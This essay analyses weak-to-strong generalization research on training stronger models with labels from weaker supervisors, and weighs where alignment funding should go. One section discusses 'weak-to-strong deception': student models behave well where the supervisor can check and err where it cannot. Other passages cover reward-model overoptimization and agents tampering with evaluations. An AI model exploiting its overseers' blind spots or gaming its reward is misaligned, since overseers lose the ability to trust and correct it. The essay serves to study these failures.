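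Weak supervision could plausibly cause this problem. A small supervisor may distinguish a good reply from a terrible one but assign probabilities near 0.5 when comparing two good ones. A student that fits those labels would score good replies almost equally, and a capable assistant writes mostly good replies. Researchers could test this by comparing the variance of the student's and the ceiling model's rewards on the same assistant's replies.

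### Training on a weak model's preferences

Some studies skip the reward model and train the strong model directly on a weak model's preferences. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization*, researchers used models with 3 billion parameters to train models with 7 or 8 billion. They first trained each weak model on preferences, then compared it with the version from before that training. Words that the training had made more likely presumably reflect the preferences the model learned, so the weak model generated replies that favored those words. The strong model first learned to imitate these replies, and then to prefer them to its own.

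Averaged across models, the method improved scores by about 16.5% over the untrained models. The researchers compared it with other ways of learning from a weak model, but not with a strong model trained on correct preferences. The result therefore shows that a weak model's preferences can improve a stronger assistant, but it doesn't show how much of the possible improvement they achieve.

There was also a small sign of the gap between a proxy and the real goal. As the researchers made the weak model favor those words more strongly, the reward implied by its own preferences kept rising, but the score from a separate reward model rose sharply up to a middle setting and then stayed fairly high.

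Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, looked at where a student goes wrong when it has a second goal. They worried that the student might behave well in areas its supervisor understands and misbehave where the supervisor can't tell, which they call weak-to-strong deception. In their first experiment, small language models taught larger ones, with up to 6.7 billion parameters, to prefer harmless replies. Some students trained only on the smaller models' labels, while others also had a conflicting goal, either an explicit reward for preferring harmful replies or extra training on helpfulness data.

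Yang and colleagues counted a model as knowing the answer to a test question if, after training on correct labels, it gave the right reply a probability of at least 0.75. They then took the questions that the student got right without the conflict but wrong with it. The deception score is the share of these questions where the strong model knew the answer and the weak model didn't.

The scores were all around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 when the supervisor was the smallest GPT-2 model. They increased with the gap in ability between supervisor and student. The pattern also appeared when Yang and colleagues trained assistants directly on the weak model's choices, using SimPO and DPO, and included stronger students such as Mistral-7B. Using only labels that were both correct and confident didn't reduce the effect, and passing the labels through a model of intermediate size reduced it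 only partly.

"Deception" suggests that the student works out what its supervisor doesn't know and takes advantage of it. In the experiment with explicit rewards for harmful preferences, the loss function offers a simpler explanation. Let w be the probability that the supervisor gives to the harmless reply. When the student leans toward the harmful reply, the extra reward has half the weight of the weak label, and the combined loss is lowest when the student gives the harmless reply a probability of

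w / 1.5

This is below 0.5 whenever w is below 0.75. A supervisor that gives 0.9 therefore moves the student back to the harmless reply, while one that gives 0.6 leaves it at 0.4, still on the harmful side. Since 0.75 is also the cutoff for what the supervisor knows, the student's errors would fall in the areas the supervisor doesn't know, even if the student couldn't identify those areas.

This can't be the full explanation, because Yang and colleagues found similar patterns with other cutoffs and with training methods that use only the supervisor's choices. But in all of these settings, correct labels are scarcer or weaker where the supervisor is unsure, so they do less to counteract a competing goal there. The researchers also note that the deception score rises faster than the share of questions known only to the strong model, and conclude that stronger models are probably more prone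 to deceive. The experiments don't separate this tendency from the effect of the scarcer or weaker labels.

The finding is worrying whatever the cause, because a supervisor who checks the student only in familiar areas would miss these errors. It probably also understates the problem for reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues trained and tested on fixed pairs of replies. They did not test methods in which the assistant generates new replies, which they left to future work. An assistant trained that way could drift toward unfamiliar areas if the reward model mistakenly scores replies there highly.

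### What a PGR of 0.97 leaves unknown

No study cited so far has trained three assistants with identical settings, using the weak supervisor, the strong student and the ceiling model as their respective reward models. The comparison would need people or a trusted gold model to rate the assistants' replies at several points in training. The work on Internal Coherence Maximization comes closest, since researchers trained an assistant with the resulting reward model, but the method has no weak supervisor. Le and colleagues used weakly supervised reward models only to choose among four replies, which is very light optimization.

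Without such a comparison, a PGR of 0.97 is little evidence of how well the student would work as a reward model when an assistant is trained against it. In an invented example, the student and the ceiling model both have α = 1 in the best-of-n formula, but β is 0.1 for the ceiling model and 0.2 for the student. At d = 1 the gains are 0.9 and 0.8, so the two look nearly equal. At d = 5 the ceiling model's gain is 2.5 and the student's is zero.

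Even a small remaining shortfall in accuracy could lead the reward model to select bad replies. Suppose the gap between supervisor and ceiling is 20 percentage points, so that a PGR of 0.97 leaves the student 0.6 points short. If the student wrongly scores one type of bad reply highest, that type could account for the whole shortfall while making up only three in every 1,000 replies. Best-of-16 sampling would then return such a reply for about 5% of prompts, and best-of-500 for about 78%. An assistant could also find kinds of bad reply that never appear in the test set, and PGR does not measure the student's errors on those.

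The student could also turn out better than 0.97 suggests, because the ceiling model may have learned labelers' habits that the student missed, and an assistant can exploit those too. The agents' method that scored 0.93 averages the judgments of 16 students. Earlier work that Aouad and colleagues cite found that combining several reward models can reduce overoptimization, but students that all learned from one supervisor may share its errors, which averaging wouldn't remove.

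There is also a practical obstacle, because the agents' chat students compare two replies, while reinforcement learning usually needs a score for a single reply. A developer could score each new reply by its probability of beating a fixed reference reply. But if the assistant became much better than the reference, nearly every reply would win with a probability close to 1. Rewards would then vary very little, and learning could slow down even if every comparison were correct.

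## What the spread implies for funding

A funder could take the low recovery in reward modeling in the 2023 results as a sign that money may help most there, or that it may achieve least. Both readings assume that reward modeling is the most important use of weak supervision for alignment.

### Whether alignment depends on reward modeling

No program can check much of what people want from an assistant, such as whether a summary keeps the important points or whether advice to a grieving user strikes the right tone, so developers train reward models on people's comparisons of replies. Chess puzzles play no such part in training an assistant. Constitutional AI was designed to reduce the need for human ratings by having a model judge replies against written principles, but Burns and colleagues noted in 2023 that it still started with a round of RLHF, which relies on those ratings.

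Developers now also use other kinds of feedback. When a program can check answers, they reward correct ones directly, which leaves RLHF mostly with style and subtler preferences, as Lambert describes. AI judges make some of the comparisons, as in UltraFeedback and the 2026 work on debate training. In 2025, Internal Coherence Maximization produced a reward model without human labels.

These substitutes leave people with less to judge, but they don't remove the supervision problem. A program can check that code passes its tests, but it can't check that the code does what the user had in mind. With written principles, a person or a model still has to judge whether a particular reply breaks them. If the judge is a model less capable than the assistant, it is a weak supervisor too.

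Developers might also stop asking for judgments that people can't make. Someone asked which of two designs is safer will pick more or less at random if they understand neither. Developers could instead train the model to follow instructions on tasks people understand, then tell it to make the design safe. This would work only if the training carried over from easy tasks to hard ones. In the 2023 experiment with easy chess puzzles, it carried over only partly.

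Burns and colleagues were interested in more than preferences. An appendix to their 2023 paper lists four abilities they would like to draw out of a superhuman model. The table pairs each with the closest task on which researchers have measured recovery.

| Ability | Question for the model | Closest measured task | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Is this statement true? | Language tasks, 2023 | About 0.25 at the widest gap, often above 0.5 for the largest students |
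| Instruction following | Does this behavior follow the user's instruction? | ChatGPT comparisons, 2023 | About 0.1 |
| Code security | Does this code have dangerous flaws or backdoors? | Judging whether programs work, 2026 | About 0.2 for most known methods, 0.47 for the agents' best |
| Safety | Does this behavior put people at risk? | Public harmlessness data, 2026 | 1.15 with Llama, 0.49 with Qwen |

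The last row pools Le and colleagues' three harmlessness datasets by dividing the total gain by the total gap. The same calculation for their three helpfulness datasets gives 0.61 with Llama and −0.73 with Qwen. Recovery was therefore higher for harmlessness with both pairs of models, but the values are imprecise because the gaps average only one to four points.

The matches are loose, since judging a school-level science answer is much easier than judging whether a superhuman model's claim about its own code is true. Still, a funder who cares about one of these abilities shouldn't treat the 10% recovered in reward modeling as a forecast for it.

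How developers use an ability also matters. Ideally, Burns and colleagues would turn it into a reward model and optimize an assistant against it. At the other extreme, people would question the model by hand, as an "oracle", which could help even if its answers were not entirely robust. No assistant would learn to exploit the oracle's errors through training, so test accuracy would predict the oracle's usefulness better than it predicts a reward model's.

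### From low recovery to a warning about RLHF

In the 2024 conference version, Burns and colleagues softened their warning about naive RLHF from "will likely scale poorly" to "may". The change was smaller than it seems, because they had already written "may" in the 2023 abstract and "could" in OpenAI's announcement. Both versions of the paper also include the stronger statement that the results suggest naive human-level supervision "will be insufficient" for superhuman models.

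The reward modeling data support a narrower claim. With the models of 2023 and one mixture of comparisons, a reward model trained in the simplest way on weak labels ended up only slightly better than its supervisor. To get from there to the failure of RLHF on superhuman models, one has to assume that

- people make errors much like those of a small language model,
- the ChatGPT comparisons resemble the judgments that people will need to make, and
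- a reward model's test accuracy determines how the trained assistant behaves.

The first assumption could be wrong and the warning too mild, since future models may copy people more easily than the 2023 students copied small models. The second is doubtful because ordinary people could judge most ChatGPT replies. The third holds only in part, as the results on overoptimization and best-of-n sampling show.

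The warning is a good argument for more research before relying on human ratings of superhuman work. It gives no reason to prefer one line of research over another, and the 2026 results have made that choice harder.

### How far the 2026 results should move a funder

Bayes' rule is one way to weigh those results. One hypothesis is that the shortfall is intrinsic to preferences, meaning that weak labels would recover little on preference data in general, even with good methods and newer models. The other is that the shortfall came from the ChatGPT data, the 2023 models or the simple training method. Each hypothesis starts with a probability of 50%. That number and all the numbers below are invented.

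The first finding is the near-full recovery on chat preferences. Give it a likelihood of 0.3 if the shortfall is intrinsic. That isn't zero, because the agents chose their methods by their scores on correct labels and the ceiling may have been low. Give it 0.7 if the shortfall isn't intrinsic, since a search can also fail for other reasons. The second finding is that one of the agents' methods brought no significant gain on a production model. Its likelihoods are 0.8 if the shortfall is intrinsic and 0.5 if not. The probability that the shortfall is intrinsic is then

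(0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.12 / 0.295 ≈ 0.41

The search result alone would lower the probability from 50% to 30%. The production trial brings it back up to 41%, so a funder who began undecided is still close to undecided.

Other inputs give different answers.

| Change to the inputs | Probability that the shortfall is intrinsic |
|---|---|
| None | 41% |
| Start at 30% | 23% |
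| Start at 70% | 62% |
| Search result less convincing (0.5 and 0.7) | 53% |
| Search result more convincing (0.1 and 0.7) | 19% |
| Production trial uninformative (0.7 and 0.7) | 30% |

The production trial should probably get less weight than 0.8 against 0.5, since it covered one method and one way of asking the model for its opinion. But the search result may also deserve less weight, which would raise the probability again.

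The calculation also multiplies the two likelihoods, which is correct only if the findings are independent once we know whether the shortfall is intrinsic. They probably aren't, because the same team produced both with methods from the same search. If the agents' methods exploited peculiarities of the two Qwen models, they would tend to score high on those models and fail elsewhere, even if preferences posed no special difficulty. Given the high score, the trial's likelihoods might then be 0.8 and 0.75, which would make the final probability 31%.

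The dependence could also work in the other direction. If preferences are hard and the agents still reached 0.97, something unusual about the small models must have helped, so a failure on a production model would be almost certain. If the probability of that failure is 0.95 when preferences are hard and 0.5 when they aren't, then after a failure the probability that preferences are hard is 45%.

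### Spending more on preferences, or less

The case for spending more on reward modeling is that preferences cover the judgments no program can check. In OpenAI's announcement, Burns and colleagues wrote that the confidence loss, the best remedy for the language tasks, "still doesn't work on ChatGPT preference data". Progress on preferences may therefore need its own methods. Some early ones were promising, and training on the text of the conversations at least doubled recovery.

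OpenAI came closest to this position as a funder. It launched a grants program along with the paper and was "especially excited" about weak-to-strong research, though it didn't single out preferences.

But ordinary preference data may not show what future overseers will lack. If a supervisor scores 63% and the ceiling is 70%, a student that recovers the whole gap instead of a tenth of it matches labelers' choices in only 6.3 more comparisons per hundred. Developers can already improve that kind of agreement by hiring more labelers, but hiring won't help them judge work that no person understands.

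A better project would use comparisons that experts can judge and most people can't, such as two long proofs or two medical treatment plans. Laypeople or small models would supply the weak labels, and the experts' choices would serve as the correct ones. Burns and colleagues propose something similar in the 2024 version, with people labeling material outside their expertise. A grant for work on preferences should probably require such data.

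The opposite position is to spend less on preference research because recovery was weakest there. No researcher or funder cited here defends it, but there is a reasonable argument for it. Grant money is limited, and researchers usually make more progress on problems where something already works. A reward model is partly predicting one labeler's taste, and no supervision method can recover a fact about quality where none exists. The money might do more for honesty or code security, where there is a fact to recover, such as whether a statement is true or whether code contains a backdoor.

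Low initial recovery is a poor predictor of how fast recovery can rise, though. The agent search raised recovery on chat preferences from 0.23 to 0.97 for about $18,000, and even a much smaller gain would be rapid progress. The narrower targets aren't clearly easier either, judging by the low recovery on coding.

A funder could instead decide in advance what would count as failure. In an appendix on research methods, Burns and colleagues propose practical usefulness as one check on whether progress is real. Their example milestone is aligning GPT-4 on instruction following with only GPT-3-level supervision. If the research never produced findings useful with current models, they would take that as evidence that it was on the wrong track. The trial on Claude Sonnet 4 was a check of this kind, and the method failed it. One failure doesn't justify cutting the work, but several failures with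 well-chosen methods would be a good reason to cut it.

Burns and colleagues also warn against applying the check too eagerly. They think empirical alignment researchers often favor work that is useful today over work that resembles the future problem. A method that helps a company train next year's assistant may depend on better labels than any future overseer could supply.

### Paying for better labels

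A third option is to improve the supervisor. The definition of PGR gives this option an advantage on tasks with low recovery. Rearranged, it reads

student = (1 − PGR) × supervisor + PGR × ceiling

If PGR is 0.1, each extra point of supervisor accuracy raises the student's accuracy by 0.9 points. If PGR is 0.8, as on the language tasks with the confidence loss, the same improvement adds only 0.2 points. A better supervisor therefore helps most when the student learns mostly what its supervisor knows. With a supervisor at 63% and a ceiling of 70%, researchers would have to raise PGR from 0.1 to about 0.23 to gain the same 0.9 points through better training.

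The formula assumes that PGR stays the same when the supervisor improves. That is a fair approximation for reward modeling, because PGR hardly changed with the compute gap between supervisor and student. On the language tasks, PGR rose with the size of the supervisor, so better labels would help more than the formula indicates.

Researchers on scalable oversight are the natural recipients of this money, and OpenAI listed the field among its funding priorities in 2023. Their evidence on preferences is thin, since every model in the study of debate-assisted labels scored near chance on its one preference dataset. More generally, Burns and colleagues point out that scalable oversight methods usually rely on some helpful structure in the task, such as being easy to break into parts or having answers that are easier to judge than to produce, and a task may have neither. However good the help is,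 people may also reach a point where they can't follow the work any further, and whether the remaining errors are corrected then depends on how the student generalizes.

Funders can support both better labels and better training, which Burns and colleagues call complementary. The three-run experiment can compare them on the same scale. A project could train one student on ordinary weak labels, one on labels from an assisted supervisor, and one on ordinary labels with a better training method, then report the accuracy and cost of each. If the project used preference data with experts' judgments as the correct labels, a funder would learn more from that comparison than from another rise in PGR on chat data.

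### Paying for tests first

The fourth option is to hold back larger sums until better tests exist. Anthropic gives the strongest reason for it. When agents can produce and try ideas at $22 an hour, the bottleneck in research could shift from ideas to evaluation, which means setting up experiments well enough that people can trust the results. Anthropic calls for searches that cover several datasets, evaluations that agents can't tamper with, and human inspection of both the results and the methods.

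Putting numbers on the choice shows when a test is worth its cost. Suppose a funder must pick between a project on training methods for weak preference labels and a project on better labels. If the shortfall is intrinsic to preferences, the training methods yield 2 units of progress and the better labels 6. If it isn't, they yield 8 and 5. At a probability of 41%, the expected values are

training methods: 0.41 × 2 + 0.59 × 8 ≈ 5.5

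better labels: 0.41 × 6 + 0.59 × 5 ≈ 5.4

The two are almost tied. Suppose a test of whether the shortfall is intrinsic gives the right answer 75% of the time. A funder who follows the result can expect about 6.3 units. If progress is proportional to the money spent, the test is worth buying as long as it costs less than about 12% of the budget. For a perfect test, the limit would be about 23%. The payoffs are made up, but in general, information is worth most when the options look about equally good and would do very differently depending on the answer.

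Several tests could supply that information. The simplest would run the three-step procedure with the same models and settings on language tasks, preferences, safety judgments and code, using data with similar gaps between supervisor and ceiling. Nobody has yet done this for language tasks and preferences with a usable preference dataset. Another test, also still missing, would compare assistants trained against the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model. Burns and colleagues raised this kind of question in 2023 when they asked whether reinforcement learning could safely optimize a reward model that had reached high recovery.

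A third kind of test would estimate how well a student has generalized when nobody knows the right answers. Burns and colleagues ask whether researchers can do this reliably, and suggest properties that a good student should have. It should be able to disagree with its supervisor's mistakes, answer consistently when a question is reworded, and need only small changes from its pretrained state. None of these is proof, because a biased student can be consistent too. But an overseer needs some warning when a method makes performance worse, as one did on coding.

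The main objection is that tests take time. If superhuman systems arrive within a few years, a funder who waits for a clear answer may have no time left to act on it. Outside researchers also can't run production-scale trials alone. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that frontier labs are uniquely placed to do work that depends on frontier models and large amounts of compute, and that independent researchers often find such work difficult. A grant can pay for the design of a production trial and an independent check of it, but the lab has to agree to run it.

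Neither objection applies to the tests on open models. These tests are the best next investment for most funders because they are cheap, can start immediately, and don't require pausing other projects.

Spreading money across all four options may protect a funder less than it seems. Burns and colleagues warn that alignment plans which look different often depend on the same assumptions. Their own plan assumes that pretrained models have no long-term goals and so won't deceive anyone at the outset. It also assumes that somewhat superhuman models will arrive long enough before much stronger ones to help solve alignment, and that concepts such as honesty come naturally to those models. If a strong model were already deceptive, a method that uses it to improve the labels could fail along with a weak-to-strong method. To hedge, a funder would need some projects that don't assume pretrained models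 start out non-deceptive.

### Where alignment money goes

OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered $10 million in 2023, in partnership with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. According to a comment on the forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*, at least half of the money came from Schmidt's philanthropy. Academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could get $150,000 for a year, half as a stipend and half for compute and research. When Burns previewed the paper in a talk, he had mentioned more than $2 million in prizes, but OpenAI moved that money into the grants.

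In its grant announcement, OpenAI listed weak-to-strong generalization first among the directions that particularly interested it, before interpretability (the study of what happens inside models) and scalable oversight. The announcement doesn't mention that recovery differed between tasks.

OpenAI formed the Superalignment team, which wrote the paper and ran the program, in July 2023. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and the company then disbanded the team and moved its work into other groups.

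OpenAI has since granted $7.5 million to a fund it doesn't control, the Alignment Project of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. This appears to be the £5.6 million that the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced on 20 February 2026. The fund reached £27 million, including contributions from other companies, philanthropies and the governments of Canada and Australia.

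UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the fund's first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The fund shortlisted 101 and supported 60, with an average of up to £450,000 each. Assessors considered relevance, feasibility, innovation, the strength of the team and whether anyone could act on the results. The announcement describes three projects in detail: an AI system built to have little agency of its own, an economic study of incentives for AI systems, and a more predictable training algorithm. It doesn't discuss weak-to-strong generalization or the difference between the tasks.

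Applicants can't infer a ranking from UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* either. The list sorts questions by academic discipline, roughly from theory to experiment, and states that an entry's length doesn't indicate its importance. It also directs readers to lists from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit.

Anthropic recommends using weak-to-strong methods on work without an answer key, such as scoping a research project. This direction relates more closely to the 2023 question, but Anthropic argues for it because alignment research involves a lot of such work, not because recovery was low in reward modeling.

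The Alignment Project is closed for now. UK AISI had planned a second round for summer 2026 but now says a similar program that year is unlikely, according to *The Alignment Project*, which promises further academic grants. The institute's smaller Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project, according to UK AISI's *Grants*, and emphasizes security and misuse. Even £50,000 would cover the computing and model costs of an agent search like Anthropic's more than three times over, though not the researchers' salaries.

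In October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million, as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported. The money is for all of the institute's work, which includes testing powerful models before release, and the government didn't set aside a share for alignment grants.

Coefficient Giving, a private philanthropic organization, has committed $160 million to Resolution, a nonprofit founded in June 2026. That is more than four times the Alignment Project's fund, and Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet" (Pirate Wires, *Resolution lands $160M commitment*, 2026). According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is outright and $52 million depends on hiring and compute needs. Resolution aims to make rigorous progress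 toward higher-confidence alignment, or to find evidence of why alignment is hard. A small part of the money will go to researchers elsewhere, so Resolution could fund the tests described above. Coefficient Giving is also looking for people to start new organizations, through a call named in its *Project Tailwind*.

Much more funding may follow. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, September 2026) tied the next wave of AI safety philanthropy to AI companies' stock market listings. Anthropic has since gone public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Those gifts will go to many causes besides AI safety, and many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until the spring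 of 2027.

Money from this source could also shrink quickly. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely it is that the leading AI companies will lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years, and suspects that several major safety funders hold much of their wealth in AI. If so, a crash would reduce many alignment budgets at once. If the shares hold their value, the sums to allocate in 2027 will be far larger than those of any grant program so far. A comparison of tasks on open models could be finished before funders make most of those decisions if it began now.
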